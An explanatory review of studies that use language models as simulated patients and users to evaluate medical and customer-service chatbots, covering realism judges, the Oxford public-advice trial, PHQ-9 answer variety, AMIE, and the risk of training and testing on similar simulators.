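Clinicians' time is expensive, so many teams have a language model rate realism instead. In the PatientAct experiment, GPT-5.4's ratings barely shifted after a change that human raters thought made the clients much less realistic. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, note that in the earlier study that introduced PATIENT-Ψ, a simulated therapy client, a judge model's fidelity scores and the experts' ratings showed opposite trends.

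In *PatientHub*, Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) tested five simulated therapy clients with the same protocol. Each client talked to a competent therapist model and a deliberately dismissive one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the clients' naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Simulator | Naturalness, competent therapist | Naturalness, dismissive therapist | Average reply with competent therapist (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
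| MindVoyager | 3.92 | 3.68 | 96.5 |
| Ψ-Doh | 3.66 | 2.96 | 53.0 |
| CARS | 3.06 | 3.22 | 26.0 |
| PATIENT-Ψ | 3.04 | 3.94 | 86.0 |
| Eeyore | 2.96 | 3.14 | 14.8 |

Changing the therapist moved PATIENT-Ψ from fourth place to first and Ψ-Doh from second to last, so the score depends on the conversation as much as on the client. Eeyore's low score is also questionable because the judge model may have penalized lifelike replies. Eeyore's developers trained it on human conversations about depression, and depressed people tend to give short replies. PatientHub does not claim that its realism scores capture clinical realism.

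### Telling simulated patients from real ones

A stricter check is to mix simulated conversations with real ones and ask people to tell them apart. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Verily, did this with chatbot users in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion.

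Their simulator models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. The man with the bleeding ulcer could therefore have the same six facts whether he is calm or frightened, and whether he writes in fragments or long paragraphs. Fifteen graders told simulated conversations from real ones with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing if half the conversations were real.

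The team then tested five patient personae on four language models, which judged how urgently each patient needed care in 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. The patients' communication style significantly altered the models' triage. This is stronger evidence than editing typed messages would give, because the researchers could compare their simulated patients with real conversations. Chat logs record what a person typed, but not the symptoms the person forgot or chose to hide, so they are better evidence about style than about disclosure.

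*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 44 simulated patients that GPT-4o played based on real doctor–patient dialogues. People did worse than chance at telling them from the real patients. But the team's analysis of more than 2,000 turns found a difference that the judges hadn't used. The simulated patients' language was formal and consistent, while the real patients varied more in emotion and style.

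### Why convincing patients can make an unrealistic population

In this invented example, a clinic has 100 real patients. Sixty answer questions in clear sentences, 20 answer in a word or two, and 20 ramble. A simulator produces 100 patients who all answer in clear sentences. Two doctor models, A and B, differ in how well they perform with each kind of patient.

| How the patient answers | Real patients | Simulated patients | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
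|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sentences | 60 | 100 | 90% | 85% |
| A word or two | 20 | 0 | 40% | 75% |
| Rambling | 20 | 0 | 50% | 75% |

A grader who reads one conversation at a time will find nothing wrong with any simulated patient, because most real patients talk the same way. The grader can only guess, and will be right about half of the time. No single conversation shows that the simulator never produces terse or rambling patients, but a grader who knew this could call every clear speaker simulated and everyone else real. That grader would be right about all 100 simulated patients and 40 of the 100 real ones, or 70% overall.

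The missing patients change the result of the test. With simulated patients, A scores 90% and B scores 85%. With real patients, each model's accuracy is the average over the three groups, weighted by their size:

A: 0.6 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 72%

B: 0.6 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.2 × 75% = 81%

The simulator overstates both scores and picks the wrong model, although every one of its patients is believable.

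Adding the missing kinds of patient helps, but their shares also affect the scores. With equal numbers of each kind, A would score 60% and B about 78%. The ranking is right, but A's score is 12 points too low because terse and rambling patients are overrepresented. Benchmarks that give every persona equal weight, or every patient two communication problems, have the same difficulty. They can show which patients a model handles badly, but estimating its overall accuracy requires knowing how common those patients are.

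Existing simulators do show this lack of variety. Language models took the place of the participants in the Oxford trial, described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, and went through each scenario ten times. In 26 of 30 scenarios, the simulated participants chose the right level of care all ten times or the wrong one all ten times.

### Real answers to the same questions

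*Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real patients question by question. The team collected the consultations and medical records of 150 Chinese gastroenterology outpatients. A language model played each patient and answered the questions the doctor had really asked, and the team compared its answers with the patient's own.

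Seven models' replies had little wording in common with the real answers. On the simplest measure, roughly the share of a reply's words that also appear in the real answer, they scored between 0.13 and 0.20. As with the word counts in SAPS, low overlap alone doesn't prove poor realism. The scores would be more useful if compared with the overlap between the answers of two real patients with similar illnesses. More informatively, the team found the replies polite, well organised and medically coherent, but too uniform, too formal and emotionally flat.

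Of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3 had the least word overlap with real answers, but a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave it the highest score for naturalness, 3.96 out of 5. Again, a judge model may reward fluent writing more than resemblance to patients.

Another weakness is that a language model helped write the reference answers for about three quarters of the patients. Some personas were rare among the original 150 patients, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite existing cases with different personas, which brought the total to 591, and experts checked the additions. Qwen2.5-72B also had the highest overlap scores of the seven models, perhaps because it had written many of the answers it was scored against.

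Jiang's team tried to make the replies less stiff by generating them in three steps. The model first gets the facts right, then adds the patient's personality and emotion, and finally adjusts the wording to the patient's memory, understanding and fluency. In one example, a doctor suggests postponing a gastroscopy. The anxious patient worries that the cause will remain unknown and is still worried after the doctor explains. The measured gains were small. With Qwen2.5-72B, naturalness rose from 3.91 to 3.97 and word overlap from 0.201 to 0.205.

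### Depressed patients who recover too quickly

Some differences appear only over a whole conversation. Hoang and colleagues used an existing collection of English conversations about depression as their human reference. The speakers were crowd workers and actors portraying or discussing depression, not a clinic's patients.

The team ran two simulators, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, on seven language models each. The simulated patients talked to a counsellor model for up to 16 turns. Another model sorted each reply into one of three stages that psychotherapy researchers use: "problem" for a repetitive story with little reflection, "transition" for a more reflective one, and "change" for a new understanding. Throughout, more than 40% of the human patients were still in the problem stage. The simulated patients were leaving it by about turn 3, and their mood was turning positive by about turn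 4.

The simulated patients' replies were much longer than the human ones, and their vocabulary was richer but varied less from patient to patient. Words and hesitations that research links with depression, such as "always" and "never", appeared in more of the simulated patients' messages than the humans', but at a lower rate per thousand tokens. This may be partly because longer messages are more likely to contain at least one.

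If simulated patients cheer up within a few turns whoever they talk to, a mediocre AI therapist will appear to help them. The counsellor model may have caused some of this quick improvement, although the findings held with a second one. Realism depended more on the choice of simulator than on the size of the language model, and some small models came closer to the human conversations than larger ones. Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated patients, and their preferences closely matched PSI-Bench's ranking (κ = 0.82).

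### The average patient

*The Average Patient* has the most detailed evidence on variety because it compares individual answers. It mainly uses the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The researchers had 17 language models fill it in as patients with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. They compared the models' answers with those of 41,714 adults in a US health survey, matching people and models by total score.

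A person can reach a symptom total of 18 by having six symptoms nearly every day and lacking the other three, or by having all nine on more than half of the days. Language models almost always produced the second pattern. At totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" 10 to 15% of the time, and the models at most 4.5%. Between 47% and 62% of real people reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with at least 99% of simulated patients. Two answer sheets from real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two from the same model.

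When prompts named moderate depression, the models' median total was 17, above the questionnaire's range of 10 to 14 for that severity. Prompts that named mild depression also produced totals above the mild range. The researchers attribute the high totals to models giving each symptom the level typical of the stated severity. For moderate depression that level is 2, and nine answers of 2 make 18.

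They also worked out a limit on how much simulated patients can differ:

H(answers) ≤ H(persona) + H(answer 1 | persona) + … + H(answer 9 | persona)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The first term on the right is the variety among the descriptions that the model receives, and each of the other terms is the randomness of one answer once the description is fixed. A choice among four severities adds at most 2 bits. The models' answers averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits each, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. For one description, the models' answers can therefore have at most the variety of 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets. The same calculation for real people gives about 1,300 to 12,500.

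A longer description raises the limit, but models may not use the extra information. The team tried 400 published descriptions of therapy clients, which could carry up to 8.6 bits, enough for each client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68% of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real people. Telling the model that people with the same severity differ, adding a biography or using a larger model also left the simulated patients much less varied than real ones.

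People faking an injury came closer than language models to the answers of injured people. In an existing study, students told to feign an injury to get a tuition discount answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals on a trauma questionnaire. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. The study had only 39 feigners and 69 injured students, but the gap is large. This is a reason to expect more varied patients from human actors than from a language model with a short prompt.

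When simulated patients vary too little, a test can fail to expose a useless AI clinician. The researchers interviewed simulated patients using a fixed script and had another model rate each symptom from the transcript. Some patients' prompts gave only a severity, while others included a real survey respondent's answers as private background. Patients with real answers lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, and the interviewing system correctly rated 96 to 98% of the symptoms as present or absent. A system that always reported every symptom would get 81% right. Patients with only a stated severity lacked almost none of the symptoms, so both systems would score about the same on them.

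The simulator's error also made the interviewing system look worse at judging severity than it was. The system put 42 to 61% of the patients with real answers in the right range, but only 20 to 26% of those with a stated severity, because they described themselves as sicker than that.

Giving models real symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. A full case record similarly determines which symptoms a simulated patient has, so the physical illnesses in VeriSim or MAQuE should lose less variation. But records rarely describe how talkative, blunt or evasive a person is, so the model is likely to use its typical manner instead.

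### Measuring the whole spread

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users of chatbots for coding and writing, using a method that could also work for conversations with patients. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, provide background and respond to the assistant. Software then sorts the descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each group. A simulator can fail by missing behaviour that real users show or by adding behaviour that they rarely show. For example, simulated patients might never ramble, or too many of them might invent symptoms.

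The team also compared real users with other real users, which gives a baseline that most studies of simulated patients lack. On coding tasks, the distance between two sets of real users was 0.028, where 0 means identical. The best of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246 from real users, almost nine times as far. The gap was larger for writing.

Comparing the raw text instead of the descriptions made every simulator look close to real users, because conversations about the same task share much of their vocabulary. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues tested 44 simulated patients, whose replies averaged 0.87 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the real ones. Similar caution applies to this score, because two patients with the same illness will mention many of the same things even if they behave very differently.

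Mehri's team found that most simulators behaved much like one another, so switching to another model may add little variety. But a mixture of two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either one alone. A team with real patient chats could use the same method to choose which simulators to combine, and in what proportions.

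## The Oxford trial: do simulated patients predict how people fare?

A simulator whose patients are too alike would still give useful results if its patients had difficulty with the same cases as real patients. Checking this requires testing one AI system on the same cases with both simulated patients and people. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford did this with chatbots that give the public medical advice, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

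### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to.

In the trial, 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Bean's team randomly assigned them to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the NHS's. The team collected 600 answers per group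 between August and October 2024.

The models also answered the same questions alone, after reading the whole scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

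In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% when tested alone. One reason is that people left out information. Of 30 conversations that the team read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added another symptom. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

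An even larger loss came after a model had made a good suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that people then listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Most tests with simulated patients would miss this problem because the doctor model gives the final diagnosis and the patient doesn't have to act on it.

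### What the slopes mean

Bean's team had GPT-4o play the participants. It went through each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. On average it scored higher than the human participants, and its choices of action produced the all-or-nothing results described earlier.

To see whether it did well and badly on the same scenarios as people, the team fitted a straight line for each chatbot:

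human accuracy on a scenario = a + b × simulated accuracy on that scenario

The slope, b, is how many points human accuracy rises for each one-point rise in simulated accuracy. If simulated scores matched human ones, b would be 1. The table gives the slopes with their 95% margins.

| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
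| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The ranges are wide because each line is based on only ten points, one per scenario, but all six end well below 1. A simulated score therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast of the human score.

The slopes are less informative about whether the simulation ranks scenarios correctly. Suppose simulated participants are always right on five scenarios and always wrong on the other five, while people are right 60% of the time on the first five and 30% on the rest. The simulation has perfectly separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones, but the slope is only 0.3. All-or-nothing results like those in the trial lower the slope in this way.

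The correlation, r, is a better measure of order, and it follows from the slope and its standard error:

t = b / SE, r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

For GPT-4o and the course of action, a margin of 0.25 with ten scenarios implies a standard error of about 0.11, which gives a t of about 3.0 and a correlation of about 0.73. The same calculation gives correlations of roughly 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. Bean's team calls the simulation weakly predictive, which is fair for the percentages, but these correlations suggest that it partly predicted which scenarios would lead people to the wrong decision. With only ten scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

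For naming conditions there is no such rescue. The correlations are close to zero for GPT-4o and Command R+ and negative for Llama 3.

These comparisons are all between scenarios, but a developer usually wants to compare chatbots. The trial can't show whether tests with simulated patients would do that accurately, because it included only three chatbots and people chose the right course of action about equally often with each.

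### How far the result reaches

The simulated participant was basic, with one paragraph of instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD. These tell GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms. They don't tell it to hold anything back, forget a date or distrust the advice. The trial is therefore good evidence against plainly prompted patients, but it didn't test patients with the controls in MAQuE, VeriSim or MedDialBench. Those controls would probably bring the simulated patients' average performance down towards the human level. To improve the predictions, they would also have to lower performance in the scenarios where people struggle.

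The simulated participant also had a harder job than most simulated patients because it had to make the final decision. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. When a chatbot suggests three conditions, GPT-4o can probably tell which one fits the symptoms, which many of the human participants couldn't do. Some of the gap between simulated and human results may come from how GPT-4o judged the advice rather than how it described the illness. Counting how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in the simulated conversations, as the team did for the human ones, would separate these two effects.

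Bean's team preregistered the human experiment but added the simulations later to help explain the results, so it could have chosen the prompt or the analysis after seeing how people did. Its choices look ordinary, though, and an established prompt leaves less room for tuning than a new one.

The trial's human participants were also acting. They were healthy adults paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels without rereading a description and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The trial doesn't show whether real patients would have done better or worse than its participants, so it compares simulated patients with an imperfect substitute for real ones.

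Researchers could test many of these doubts at little expense, because the team has published its scenarios and conversations. They could run a more elaborate simulated patient through the team's ten scenarios and see whether it predicts the human results better. Ten scenarios are enough to detect only a large improvement, so a repeat with 50 or 100 would be much more informative.

Bean's team concludes that developers and regulators should judge how a medical chatbot interacts mainly by testing it with people, and should do so before the public gets access. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares this to requiring clinical trials for new medicines. The trial supports the team's conclusion for chatbots that leave the decision to the user. It also shows that such testing can be affordable, since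 paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each comes to about £2,900. The models tested are old, and the team expects newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but says it's unclear whether people using them would do better.

### Customers instead of patients

Two studies of customer service made the same comparison, one with many more simulators and the other with people from four countries. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles a customer's request, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records.

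Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators more often tried another approach. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), simulated chatbot users likewise disclosed more than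 real ones and gave much more positive feedback.

With four simulators trained specially to imitate people or users, success rates were lower than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' poor understanding of their instructions, so a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. The team also rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the differences it had found and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted success less accurately.

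The success rates should be treated with some caution, because the program that checks the records often gave results that differed from the customers' judgments. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a simulator predicts results equally well for different groups. They first changed only the model playing the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Success on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of almost nine points, which is larger than many published improvements between agents.

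They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels. The table gives that average gap for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Average gap from simulated users, in points | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
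| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated users were the worst substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The simulated score is the same for every group, so the simulator will usually be too optimistic for a group that the agent serves badly. Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But the Standard American English speakers were White and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

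Part of the average gap is an artefact of how the team measured difficulty. It sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then used those same runs as the simulated result. If the agent failed all five runs of a task, that may have been partly bad luck, so almost any second set of runs, with people or with the same simulator, would have a higher success rate. This probably explains some of the 30.8% success rate among US participants on tasks where simulated users never succeeded. Repeating the simulated runs would show how much. The artefact affects every group, so it can't easily explain why the gap was larger for some than for others.

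Conversations with simulated users and with real people also failed for different reasons. In 45 failed conversations with simulated users, the researchers blamed the agent alone in 49% and the user alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24% and the user in 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and overlook how often real customers misunderstand or leave something out. Many of the Oxford conversations went wrong in the same way.

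Neither study involved health, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that differences in style and culture would matter more in long conversations about health, but they haven't tested this. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents using simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds.

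### AMIE: simulated patients in training, people in testing

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) learned from simulated patients, but its main tests used people. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) trained the language model PaLM 2 on medical questions, on about 89,000 transcripts of real US consultations, and on dialogues in which AMIE played every part.

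To make one of these dialogues, AMIE wrote a case for a given disease, using facts from a web search. One copy then played the patient and another the doctor, while a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, which knew the diagnosis, criticised the doctor, and the doctor started again with the same patient. After two rounds of criticism, the dialogue was added to the training data if the doctor had reached a correct diagnosis. Each round of training added 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions, and the improved AMIE then played all the parts in the next.

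The team wanted simulated dialogues partly because the real transcripts covered too few diseases and were full of slang, interruptions and unfinished references. Other researchers add these same speech features to simulated patients to make them realistic. In a separate test on simulated patients, AMIE handled many personalities but diagnosed less accurately when patients had low English literacy.

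The main test used 20 human actors and 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. For each scenario, an actor held two text consultations, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, without knowing which was which. Specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate and rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE diagnosed about as well from the physicians' transcripts as from its own, so its advantage came from reasoning about the answers, and there was no sign that it asked better questions.

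Because the actors were people, the result can't be due to AMIE having learned the habits of its own simulated patient. But the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with experience of exams, so they knew what makes an answer useful, which members of the public in the Oxford trial often didn't.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE with real patients. It interviewed 100 adults by text, up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. It ran on Gemini 2.5, and the team had refined its instructions using simulated patients and clinicians' feedback. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. The diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of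 cases and among its top three in 75%.

These results are encouraging, but the patients were a favourable group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and everyone had a single main complaint, spoke English as their primary language and used a computer, not a phone. The study had no comparison group. The treating doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced some of the diagnoses that later counted as correct. Blinded raters found AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the doctors', though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

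The Boston and Oxford results don't conflict, because AMIE led the interview and passed its findings to a doctor, whereas the Oxford chatbots answered whatever people chose to ask and left the decisions to them. The Boston study doesn't show whether simulated patients would have predicted its results, because it didn't include simulated versions of its 100 people. Simulating them from their charts would allow a comparison with real patients, which the Oxford trial couldn't make because its participants were following scripts.

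### Training and testing on similar simulators

Developers increasingly train doctor models on simulated patients and then report scores from tests that use simulated patients too. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, reward a doctor model for each question in proportion to the atomic facts that it obtains:

reward for a question = sum of the weights of the facts it newly obtained

A fact's weight depends on how much it raises the model's estimated probability of the right answer, averaged over many combinations with the other facts. Suppose the black stools of the man with the bleeding ulcer have a weight of 0.3 and his tiredness 0.05. A question that reveals the stools then scores six times as much as one that reveals the tiredness, and asking about the stools again scores nothing. This weighting fixes the main weakness of coverage, which counts every fact equally.

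But the model learns what works on the patient it practises with. If that patient answers every specific question truthfully, the model has no reason to learn to rephrase questions or return to topics a patient avoided. If the patient refuses open questions, as SAPS's does, the model learns to stop asking them. A test with a similar patient would reward both habits, so the score would rise whether or not the model had become better at interviewing people.

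Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured this effect outside medicine. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One user was a language model told to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Judge models then scored each assistant out of 100 with each of these two users.

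| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the user trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, but are almost ten points apart when tested with the more realistic one. The team then had 283 people use the assistants for writing tasks and choose between their replies. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance, even though it had gained 20 points in simulation. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time.

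Using a larger role-playing model as the simulator didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on human messages did. This is the best evidence that simulators should learn from records of real people. A medical version would need many real conversations between patients and chatbots. It is easier to test a doctor model on a patient simulator that it never trained with, and in this study that kind of test gave early warning of the result with people.

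The clearest medical case of gains from simulated training carrying over to people comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on simulated psychiatric patients, which raised its clinical skill score on 127 simulated cases from 0.379 to 0.706. The team, mostly at Google, then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 scenarios, once with the trained model and once with the original. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, scored the trained one higher in 46 of the 60. They rated its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of cases, against 33% for the original.

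This is weaker evidence about real patients for two reasons. The psychiatrists playing patients followed rules about when to reveal important facts, judging at each turn whether the model had built enough trust and asked the right question. The simulated cases used the same two conditions, so the psychiatrists were behaving partly like the simulator. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, against 8 for the original. A psychiatrist in a study will answer 60 questions, but a distressed person might give up long before the end.

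Simulated users based on real conversations need similar precautions. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses such users, checked by local teams, to test triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India. Its developers still found that real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and they recommend monitoring the chatbots after release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the users and scored the chatbots. The developers don't think this biased the scores of chatbots that run on other companies' models, because the scoring covers only the chatbot's replies. But if a chatbot were built on Claude, a related model would be playing its users and scoring its replies.
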